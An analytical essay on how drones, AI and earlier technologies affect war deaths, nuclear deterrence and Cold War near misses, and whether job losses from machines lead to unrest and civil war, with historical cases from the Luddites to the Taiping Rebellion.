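In 1877 the American inventor Richard Gatling explained that he had designed his rapid-firing gun to save lives. He reasoned that if one man could do the fighting of a hundred, countries would need smaller armies and fewer soldiers would die. Armies grew instead, because rival states combined better weapons with more men.

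His reasoning may have been more accurate for later weapons. Onorato and colleagues found that wartime armies were more than a million men smaller after 1970, when cruise missiles and other guided weapons allowed states to hit distant targets precisely. This evidence is weaker than their evidence on railways because great powers fought few wars after 1970, nuclear weapons give similar results in the same tests, and the link with cruise missiles disappears if both world wars are left out.

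Ukraine is now the best place to see whether machines can replace soldiers. According to official Ukrainian figures reported by Rushton (2026) in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, drones killed or irrecoverably wounded 32,739 Russian soldiers in September 2026, about 70% of that month's total of 46,230. These are one side's figures for its enemy's losses. Ukrainian units also record their drone strikes on video and earn points toward new equipment for verified hits, so they have good reason to document drone casualties more fully than other casualties.

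Higher figures usually measure something else. The 95% given by Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, is drones' share of strikes, many of which may hit equipment or miss (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

Even a reliable estimate of the share of casualties caused by drones would not show whether drones have raised the death toll. Artillery caused most wounds in the First World War, and if drones mainly replace artillery, the number of deaths could stay the same. The death toll depends on how many soldiers are within reach of the enemy and how likely each of them is to die.

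In some places, fewer soldiers are now within reach of enemy weapons. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that in some sectors at most 12 Ukrainian soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front, supported by drones, ground robots, mines and artillery. Ukraine did this partly to save lives, but also because it has too few soldiers to fill the trenches. Many of its front-line units have just 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have.

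The danger has probably grown for soldiers who remain at the front. The zone in which drones can easily find and kill them extends up to 20 kilometres, which makes it very hard to evacuate the wounded. *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*, an article in the Ukrainian publication UNITED24 Media, cites commanders who say that up to 70% of Russian casualties now die. In many earlier wars, about a quarter did. If both figures were accurate, total casualties would have to fall by nearly two thirds to keep deaths the same. The 70% figure is probably too high in general, especially if the commanders did not count lighter wounds.

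People still pilot most of these drones, so the Ukrainian evidence is mainly about cheap precision weapons. Autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement, would change the numbers again. One person could direct many drones at once, and jamming the radio link would no longer stop them.

### Mass production

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues at RAND, 2026) assesses how AI might affect four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. It recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI for mass, deception, flexible command and cyber resilience.

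The argument for mass uses Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the First World War era. In this model, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* gives the example of 300 advanced autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as the simpler drones they face. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. A force of 950 simpler drones has a strength of 950², or 902,500, so it wins with about 300 drones left.

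The larger force could also be cheaper. The RAND researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 jet would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 crewed ones. The model assumes that every aircraft can attack any enemy aircraft, which real battles rarely allow, but the general advantage of having many cheap aircraft does not depend on the exact figures.

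No pilots die in this example, and a war fought mainly between machines could kill far fewer soldiers, but it could also last longer. In 1917, soldiers in about half of France's divisions refused orders to attack, and Russia's army fell apart, which took Russia out of the war. Robots do not mutiny, and losing them does not leave grieving families who turn against the government. A state with working factories might therefore continue a war that its people would never have agreed to fight in person, while attacks on its cities and power stations killed civilians.

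Factories would then be obvious targets, as they were in the Second World War. Short-range drones already endanger civilians. UN monitors found that they caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon.

AI may affect production more than it affects any particular weapon. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) compares AI to electricity, which armies used for communications, transport and fortifications, and which also made factories more productive. Countries with a strong electrical industry gained the most. In 1904, Russia became the first country to jam enemy radio signals in combat, but its weak industry kept it from using electricity as fully as Britain did.

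If AI affects war as industrial technology did, it could help states make far more weapons, just as factories helped them make far more shells. Ding and Dafoe, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect the effects to take decades. They might come much sooner for a state with AI that could design and run drone factories.

### Faster decisions

AI is already speeding up attacks. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran, a much larger campaign than the June 2025 raids. AI tools helped combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports a reduction in decision times from days to minutes.

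An army that can choose targets faster can kill more people per day, unless it runs short of weapons or legitimate targets. It could also win sooner, or use its better information to avoid hitting civilians. But people need time to check a target, and an army that approves hundreds of strikes a day may spend less time checking each one.

Speed also affects whether a small war becomes a large one. In August 1914 the Kaiser briefly hoped to fight only Russia and asked his generals to send the whole army east. The younger Moltke refused because the change would ruin the railway timetables, although the head of the army's railway section later insisted it had been possible. If each side's AI systems recommended a response within minutes, leaders could have even less time to stop an escalation.

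The RAND study gives some reason to doubt that AI will make war completely fast and transparent. Armies could use AI to manage decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements, giving the enemy's systems too many possible targets to sort through. Better hiding would protect soldiers and might discourage surprise attacks. It would also make mistakes more likely, and if armies hid among civilians, more civilians would die.

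### Rules for autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, UN talks ended with a pledge to develop rules for autonomous weapons within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

Rules that require human control could reduce mistaken attacks and slow escalation. Compliance would be hard to verify, since a drone with a human pilot can look identical to one that chooses its own targets, and a software update may be enough to turn one into the other. The rules also would not limit how many drones a country could build. In the First World War, people aimed and fired every gun, and how long the guns could keep firing depended mainly on the number of shells.

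## Nuclear weapons and the absence of great-power war since 1945

No two great powers, meaning states strong enough to fight any other, have fought a full-scale war while both had nuclear weapons. This is despite the atomic bomb arriving at the start of a bitter rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the world having more than 60,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s. It is the strongest case of a revolutionary weapon that did not lead to war between its owners, and it shows that deadlier weapons do not always lead to deadlier wars.

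Nuclear-armed states have fought each other on a smaller scale. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea, Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought a war in 1999 that killed perhaps 1,000 soldiers. China fought the United States in Korea before it had the bomb, and some scholars count that as a great-power war. The superpowers also took opposite sides in wars that killed millions of people in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan.

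### Secure second strike

A state has a secure second strike if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. States usually rely on submarines for this because they are hard to find, but they also put missiles on trucks and in concrete silos. Two rivals that both have a secure second strike are mutually vulnerable, meaning that neither can protect its cities from the other, even if it is winning on the battlefield.

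In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon follows the economist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed war mainly by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. He gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7% of the American population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to be safe from a determined great power. Today a small arsenal makes North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads.

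Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one. In the bargaining model, conquest becomes very unlikely because the harm it could bring would outweigh even a large loss of power. But nuclear war remains possible in any crisis over something both sides care about deeply.

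### Berlin and Cuba

The most dangerous years came before both the United States and the Soviet Union had a secure second-strike capability. For about a decade after the American monopoly ended in 1949, they relied mainly on bombers, which a surprise attack could destroy on the ground, so each had reason to fear waiting in a crisis. American missile submarines began patrols in 1960, but the Soviet Union had no comparable force until later in the decade.

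Leaders also misjudged the new weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that such misjudgments make arms races most dangerous in their early stages. In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers, and then in missiles. It was behind in both, but the United States built more weapons in response and widened its lead.

Berlin was the main point of conflict in Europe. Stalin blockaded the western half of the city in 1948–49, and his successor Nikita Khrushchev began demanding in 1958 that Western troops leave. In October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the border there for about sixteen hours.

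A year later, Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly because the Soviet Union had few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. President Kennedy blockaded the island, while some of his advisers urged an invasion. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

An invasion would have been even riskier than Kennedy knew. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December 1962, and American intelligence never detected them. Documents in another of the Archive's collections show that these warheads included tactical weapons, which Soviet troops could have used against a landing.

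No later crisis between the superpowers was as severe as the Cuban missile crisis. Their secure second-strike forces probably helped, but other things changed at the same time. The Berlin Wall, built in 1961, had made Berlin less contested, and the scare over Cuba led both governments to set up a hotline.

### The near misses

During the Cuban missile crisis the Soviet Union sent four submarines toward the island, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October one of them, B-59, had to surface to recharge its batteries. American planes flew just above it with searchlights on and fired their cannons nearby. The National Security Archive (2022) concludes from several testimonies that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered his crew to dive and prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer blocking the narrow stairway delayed Savitsky. Meanwhile Vasily Arkhipov, a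 senior officer on board, saw that the Americans were only signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the torpedo crew.

The evidence for this famous account is limited. In his only public talk on the incident, Arkhipov said that a captain could have dived and assumed he was at war, but he mentioned neither a nuclear order nor his own role. The men who described the order did not see the exchange on the tower. According to Peace News, three officers agreed that Savitsky gave the order while the submarine was still underwater and then changed his mind. It also reports that Savitsky needed the consent of two other officers to fire.

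On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software simulating an attack had somehow entered the live warning system. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, although the president was not on board.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent President Carter a reassuring account of the 1979 NORAD false alarm, forwarded by the national security adviser's military assistant (Odom, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Brown wrote that staff noticed within a minute that satellites and radars showed no launches, and judged the alarm false in under six minutes. No nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown's timeline is hard to reconcile with a later National Security Archive summary, which says NORAD concluded eight minutes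 after the first warning that an attack was under way.

The best-known part of the story may not have happened in 1979. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recalled a night-time call about 2,200 incoming missiles and said he was a minute from waking the president when he heard it was a false alarm. Notes that Odom took at the time cast doubt on that date. Brzezinski may have been thinking of an alarm in June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent chip put false numbers into warning messages and bomber crews started their engines.

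The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that tensions were low in 1979, so staff were sceptical from the start. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same false alarm could have ended much worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that day.

On 26 September 1983, during a period of high Cold War tension, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) credits Petrov with preventing a nuclear catastrophe. Sceptics argue that he could not launch anything himself, and that his superiors would probably have waited for radar to confirm the attack.

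In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain, supplied documents suggesting that Soviet officials feared the exercise was a prelude to a real attack. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA's leaders spent more than a year dismissing this fear as propaganda. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that by 1990 a presidential advisory board had concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

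The historian Simon Miles rejects this conclusion in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He found in the archives of former Soviet allies that their observers had watched the exercise calmly. The intelligence project that supposedly raised the alarm was nowhere near operational. The dispute continues because many Soviet military records remain closed, but Miles's evidence makes the most dramatic versions of the story hard to believe. Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles's article in *Article Review 1024*, notes that many of the most famous Cold War anecdotes are inaccurate.

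On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had warned Russia, but the message never reached the crews. The rocket looked like an American submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear launch. Within minutes, officers saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Relations with Washington were fairly good, and sceptics doubt that Yeltsin seriously considered retaliating.

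### What survival shows about the risk

Eighty years without a nuclear war may seem to show that the risk was small, but it rules out only quite high risks:

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% |

The absence of great-power war since 1945 would be only about twice as likely if the annual risk were 0.1% as it would be if the risk were 1%.

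Even this comparison may overstate the evidence, because people can look back only from a world in which they survived. If a nuclear war killed everyone, every historian would find a past without one, however high the risk had been. A real nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, so the distortion would be smaller. If a war would have left half as many people to look back, then, counting people across both possible outcomes, about 62% would see a peaceful past at an annual risk of 1%, compared with 96% at a risk of 0.1%. This reduces the evidence for the lower risk from about 2 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. Philosophers disagree about whether to make this correction.

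Near misses can reveal more about the risk of nuclear war than survival alone, because they leave witnesses, but their value as evidence depends on how close each one came. If each of the five described above had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of at least one doing so was about 5%. If each had a 20% chance, it was about 67%. Estimates of the total risk therefore depend heavily on the disputes over Arkhipov's role and Able Archer. Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost forty years, so other incidents may still be secret.

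Rendall and colleagues warn that past success has made governments complacent, although deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run. They are right about the long run if the annual risk stays above some fixed level. At 1% a year, the chance of a war reaches one half after 69 years. But the risk could fall over time, in which case failure would not be inevitable.

### Rival explanations of the peace

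The long peace between great powers since 1945 could be chance, and there is not yet enough data on wars to tell. If it is not chance, nuclear deterrence is the most obvious explanation. The superpowers had the rivalry and the armies for a third world war, and their leaders backed down when one came close. The political scientist John Mueller has argued since the 1980s that memories of the Second World War would have been enough to stop them without nuclear weapons. But Europe was at war again less than 21 years after the First World War ended, so memories of one world war do not seem to be a reliable way to prevent another.

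Nuclear weapons have not deterred every attack on the states that have them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. None of these attacks was likely to destroy the state attacked, which suggests that nuclear weapons deter threats to a state's survival better than they deter limited attacks on territory it holds.

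Trade is a poor explanation for the Cold War peace because the superpowers traded little with each other. Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war. Trade may do more to restrain China and the United States today, since each would lose much more than the Cold War superpowers would have if trade between them stopped. Democracies have rarely, if ever, fought one another, which could help explain the peace between France and Germany, but neither the Soviet Union nor China was a democracy.

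The norm against conquest could explain why many states without nuclear weapons have also kept their borders. Since 1945 governments have mostly refused to recognize territory taken by force, and states now very rarely absorb whole countries. The norm has restrained great powers less reliably. Soviet troops invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia to keep their governments under Soviet control, and Russia has annexed Ukrainian territory since 2014.

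Luck may also have played a part, whichever of these explanations is right. Deterrence can remove the reasons for starting a nuclear war on purpose without removing the danger of starting one by mistake. A mixture of deterrence and luck seems the most plausible explanation for the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. If so, AI could endanger peace by weakening deterrence or by making mistakes more likely.

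### Whether AI could make a nuclear attack safe

To escape mutual vulnerability, a state would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, or stop nearly every weapon fired in return. Fearon argues that AI will make neither reliable, even if it becomes far more capable than people.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Suppose a state has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all 200 is 13%. Even at 99.9% each, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives.

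The attacker would not know these percentages either. The operation has thousands of steps and nobody could rehearse it against the real target, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could add decoys to make the problem harder. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines into Lake Superior and Russia could move its own into Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships that hunt them.

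A cyberattack might disable many launchers at once through their command system. Fearon replies that states can disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use printed codes. The effect would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

A perfect defence would be harder still. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel with decoys, and a state that could no longer rely on missiles could deliver bombs in other ways. It could try to smuggle small nuclear weapons into a rival's cities, as drug traffickers smuggle huge volumes of goods past border guards. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack air bases. So even if AI made a state's economy enormously larger, the state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

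Fearon sets aside AI with almost unlimited powers, such as control over people's minds, because no policy could protect against it. But a real system might do things nobody has thought to rule out. Rendall and colleagues compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a reason to be less confident in Fearon's conclusion, but it doesn't show any specific way around the obstacles.

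### Whether countermeasures would arrive in time

Fearon's case depends heavily on countermeasures, and many of them take years to put in place. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, note that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A state can send more submarines to sea or disperse its bombers quickly, but if AI found a basic weakness in those submarines, a replacement might come too late.

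Generous and colleagues also show that past rates of progress can badly mislead planners. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the structure of the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, scientists would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached within a few years. But predicting protein structure is a computing problem, while a disarming strike also needs thousands of machines to work as planned on their first use. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some the United States has developed but never deployed, though they accept that this could set off an arms race.

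Owen Cotton-Barratt is more worried than Fearon about a fast transition. Deterrence works because a state that starts a nuclear war can expect retaliation. A state far ahead in AI might develop technology its rivals did not know about and use it to prevent them from retaliating. A rival that expected this would have a reason for preventive war, so the danger could begin before any state could carry out a disarming strike.

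*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies more specific threats. Autonomous weapons could attack command systems very quickly, AI could help locate submarines and missiles, and advice from AI could make leaders more likely to escalate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that rapid growth could undermine nuclear deterrents even under an agreement that solved AI's other risks. It suggests that states might also need guarantees that AI development will not threaten their deterrents.

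Fearon is probably right that a reliable disarming strike would remain extremely hard for a long time. Cotton-Barratt's argument is strongest if AI progresses much faster than the military can adapt, and if one state keeps its progress secret.

### What leaders might believe

Leaders who wrongly feared a disarming strike might still fire first in a crisis. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely but accepts that mutual fear of this kind could be dangerous. The fear may also be harder to correct than the mistaken belief in a missile gap in the 1950s, because analysts could eventually count missiles using satellites but cannot measure progress in AI that way.

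Leaders might also have less time to discover a mistake. AI Frontiers argues that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut response time from roughly 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Satellites could still detect the rockets that launch these weapons, so warning time may shrink by less. But even by Brown's account, staff needed nearly six minutes to dismiss the 1979 alarm.

In 1979, people caught an error on NORAD's display by comparing it with data from separate satellites and radars. If AI combined such sources into a single assessment, officers might lose that check, especially if the system had been right for years and they could not see how it reached its conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists warns that people under pressure tend to defer to automated systems. AI could also help by spotting inconsistencies faster than people, but only if the sources remained separate.

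American law requires human involvement in any decision to launch nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of that decision. AI Frontiers confidently claims that no leader would hand it to AI. However, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system meant to retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders, though a few officers still had a role in it. A state that feared a fast disarming strike might be tempted to automate more of the decision, which would make accidental war more likely.

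Cotton-Barratt recommends giving leaders a shared understanding of the situation and making credible commitments to share power as well as wealth after the transition. AI might help governments analyse their choices and negotiate such commitments. But Cotton-Barratt expects the risk to rise before AI tools are good enough and trusted enough to reduce it.

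## Lost livelihoods, unrest and civil war

Nuclear weapons may stop great powers from fighting each other, but they do not prevent civil wars, which have been the most common kind of war since 1945. New technology might contribute to such a war by taking away people's work. In the proposed chain, machines remove livelihoods, grievances grow and people organize. The state then gives way or uses force, and the violence either dies down or spreads. Past episodes stopped at very different points:

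| Episode | Main economic pressures | How far it went | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Textile machinery, wartime slump, food prices | Machine-breaking, then repression | 50 |
| Swing riots, 1830–32 | Threshing machines, low wages, poor harvest | Riots, then repression and some concessions | 20 |
| Revolutions of 1848–49 | Food prices, industrial slump | Revolutions and wars | Tens of thousands |
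| Germany, 1930–33 | Depression, spending cuts | An extremist party gained power | Hundreds before 1933, millions afterwards |
| Taiping Rebellion, 1850–64 | Famine, taxes, shifting trade | Civil war | 20–30 million |

Machines did most to cause the unrest in the two episodes with the fewest deaths.

### The Luddites

In 1811 knitters around Nottingham began smashing the frames they used to make stockings. The stocking frame was more than two hundred years old, and the knitters complained that employers were using it to make shoddy goods with untrained, badly paid workers. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked newer machines that were replacing them. War with France had also closed export markets, and food was expensive.

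Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, writes that Luddites smashed more than a thousand machines between 1811 and 1817, and that the government deployed up to 14,000 troops against them. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812. Luddites murdered a Yorkshire mill owner, and guards and soldiers shot some attackers, but most of the deaths were court-ordered hangings.

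The power loom later ruined far more people. Britain had more than 200,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s, and most of their jobs disappeared over the next thirty years. Weavers destroyed about a thousand power looms in Lancashire in 1826, and many later joined Chartism, a mass movement for the vote, but no civil war followed.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, provided up to half of an English farm worker's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830, after bad weather and a poor harvest, labourers in Kent began destroying the machines. The movement took the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing, and led to more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest in 45 counties.

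In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) measured how much threshing machines contributed to the riots. They searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for records of the machines in 9,674 parishes, the small local districts of the time. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

That comparison could be misleading, because farmers who expected riots may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Before 1830, parishes with heavy and light soils had similar levels of unrest. After the machines spread, the parishes with lighter soil had more of them and more riots.

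By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simpler estimate. The larger figure is too high to take literally, because the data include about 600 machines, which would imply 3,900 riots, more than took place. Most machines were probably never advertised. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertised one, so each recorded machine represents many others. The soil might also have affected unrest other than through machines, for example if wheat farms relied more on labourers hired by the season.

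There is still strong evidence that machines made riots more likely. The link was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns, where displaced workers had fewer other jobs. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers once grazed animals. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots, like a wildfire, needed the right conditions as well as a spark.

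Army units put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of these and shipped nearly 500 people to Australia. As far as historians know, the rioters killed nobody. Many farmers raised wages or gave up their machines, at least for a time.

### The revolutions of 1848

Early in 1848, revolutions broke out in France, the Austrian Empire and many German and Italian states. Industrialization had given some people a reason to join. Factory goods had undercut artisans across Europe, and boatmen on the Rhine attacked the steamships that were taking their trade. But Britain and Belgium, the most industrialized countries in Europe, had no revolution.

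Food prices explain the timing better. Blight ruined the potato crop from 1845, and grain harvests failed in 1846. As families spent more on bread, they bought fewer manufactured goods, and many artisans and factory workers lost their jobs. In a 2001 study of 27 European countries, the economists Helge Berger and Mark Spoerer concluded that immediate economic misery, and the fear of it, triggered the revolutions.

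Hunger alone was not enough to cause a revolution. About a million people died in Ireland's famine, yet its 1848 rising ended after a single skirmish. Food prices had also fallen in much of Europe by the time that year's revolutions began, and many revolutionaries wanted constitutions or national independence rather than cheaper food.

The bloodiest fighting in Paris in 1848 began over unemployment relief. After the king was overthrown in February, the new government set up National Workshops that paid more than 100,000 unemployed people. When it moved to close them in June, workers built barricades, and several thousand people died in four days. But most deaths in the revolutions of 1848–49 came from wars over Hungarian and Italian independence, in which industrial change played little part.

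### Austerity and the Nazi vote

The Nazi Party won 2.6% of the German vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, while registered unemployment rose to about six million. German firms had eliminated some jobs by mechanizing mines and factories during the 1920s, but the steep rise in unemployment after 1929 came mainly from the worldwide depression.

The Nazis gained more votes from people such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who had lost income but were unlikely to become unemployed, than from the unemployed. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues found in 2008 that unemployed people tended to turn to the Communists.

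Government policy made the hardship worse. From 1930 to 1932, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), by Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues, examined four elections in about a thousand districts and found that the Nazis did better where austerity was deeper. Austerity was often deepest where the depression was worst, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The researchers therefore also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, and found the same link.

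Radio and other propaganda may also have affected the vote, and votes alone did not bring the Nazis to power. Their vote share had fallen to 33% by November 1932, but conservative politicians then helped make Hitler chancellor because they hoped to control him. Street fighting had killed hundreds of people by then, but the Nazis killed millions only once they controlled the police, the army and the civil service. Economic hardship can therefore contribute to mass killing without a civil war, by helping a violent party take over a strong state.

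### The Taiping Rebellion

The state was weak in China during the Taiping Rebellion, unlike in Germany. Machines had little to do with the rebellion's start, since China had few of them in 1850 and foreign factory cloth had barely reached Guangxi, the poor southern province where the rebellion began.

Foreign technology did contribute indirectly. Britain used steamships as well as sailing ships to win the First Opium War of 1839–42 and forced China to open more ports. Trade that had gone overland to Canton moved to Shanghai, and porters and boatmen on the old routes lost their work. British patrols also drove pirates from the coast up the rivers into Guangxi.

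Evidence from northern China suggests that losing a trade route can lead to revolt. Yiming Cao and Shuo Chen studied 575 counties over 262 years in *Rebel on the Canal* (2022). After the government began moving grain by sea instead of along the Grand Canal, rebellions more than doubled in counties along the canal, relative to other counties. But the Taiping Rebellion began far to the south, and the change in transport resulted from a government decision rather than a new invention.

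Other pressures on Guangxi were at least as important. China's population had more than doubled since 1700, groups fought over scarce land, and bad harvests brought hunger in 1849 and 1850. Peasants earned copper coins but owed taxes valued in silver, which had become much more expensive. Earlier rebellions and the Opium War had used up most of the imperial treasury, so the government had little money for relief or soldiers.

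These conditions led to banditry and small revolts across southern China. Hong Xiuquan, a teacher who had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations, turned local discontent into a much larger movement. He read a Christian pamphlet and came to believe he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers shared their property, obeyed strict rules and expected a heavenly kingdom. Guangxi would probably still have had revolts without this religion, but they seem unlikely to have grown into a rival state that held Nanjing for eleven years.

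The government sent too few troops at first, and the rebels defeated them. It won only after provincial officials raised new armies, funded partly by a new tax on goods in transit. By then both sides had repeatedly fought over and stripped some of China's richest farmland, and famine and disease caused most of the deaths. Technology was at most a minor cause of the war, and the state's inability to end it quickly probably contributed more to the death toll.

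### Income shocks across countries

Comparisons of many countries can test whether economic hardship generally leads to violence. *Austerity and Anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) studied budget cuts and unrest in Europe from 1919 to 2008. It counted events ranging from demonstrations and general strikes to assassinations and attempted revolutions (quoted in The Monkey Cage, *Do Austerity Measures Increase the Risk of Social Chaos?*, 2011). All of these were rare in normal years. Unrest increased after governments cut spending but hardly rose after tax increases, and economic downturns did not explain the difference.

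Ponticelli and Voth found the link only in democracies, possibly because protesters in dictatorships face harsher punishment. *Austerity and Anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth 2011), an earlier version of the study, reached a different result on types of government, so the finding about democracies is less secure than the main one. More demonstrations do not necessarily mean many more deaths.

Evidence on civil war comes mostly from poorer countries. In 2004 Edward Miguel and colleagues used changes in rainfall to study how economic growth affected civil conflict in 41 African countries, since drought reduces farm income and rebels cannot cause it. They found that a fall in growth of five percentage points raised the likelihood of conflict the following year by about half. Later researchers found that this result depended on the years covered and how rainfall was measured. In 2014 Samuel Bazzi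 and Christopher Blattman found that changes in export prices had little effect on whether new conflicts began, although higher prices seemed to help end existing ones.

Who gains and who loses from an economic change may matter more than whether the country as a whole gets richer. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found in 2013 that violence in Colombia's coffee regions rose when coffee prices fell, while violence in its oil regions rose when oil prices increased. Coffee employs many people, so a lower price cuts wages and makes joining an armed group more attractive. Oil employs few, so a higher price mostly gives armed groups more to steal or extort. A technology that makes a country richer while employing fewer people could have both effects at once.

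### Relief and the power of the state

Governments can weaken the link between lost income and violence by replacing some of the income. India's rural employment scheme, introduced from 2006, guaranteed poor households up to 100 days of paid work a year. The economist Thiemo Fetzer found that poor monsoons led to more violence in the Maoist insurgency before the scheme, and that this link largely disappeared afterwards. England in 1830 also had poor relief, though it was under great strain.

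Relief can prevent a rebellion without satisfying everyone, if it convinces enough people that rebelling is worse than waiting. Withdrawing relief suddenly, as in Paris, can be especially dangerous because it hurts many people in the same place at once and gives them an obvious government decision to blame.

Where relief fails, the outcome depends on whether the state can contain the violence. James Fearon and David Laitin studied civil wars from 1945 to 1999 and found that poverty and political instability predicted them better than ethnic diversity or measures of grievance. They argued that aggrieved people exist almost everywhere, but rebels survive mainly where police and armies are weak. Britain could send troops to Nottinghamshire or Kent within days, while China's rebels had years to build an army.

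A strong state can also prevent civil war through terror, or kill far more people than a rebellion would, so containing unrest does not necessarily prevent mass death.

### The optimists' case

Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, argues that technology has historically made lives better. The long-run evidence strongly supports this. Industrial workers' grandchildren ate better, lived longer and earned far more than the Luddites had. The unrest that machines caused in Britain was also small, even by the standards of the time.

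The gains took a long time to reach workers, though. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per British worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker, but a weaver who lost his trade in the 1820s could easily have died before his family benefited.

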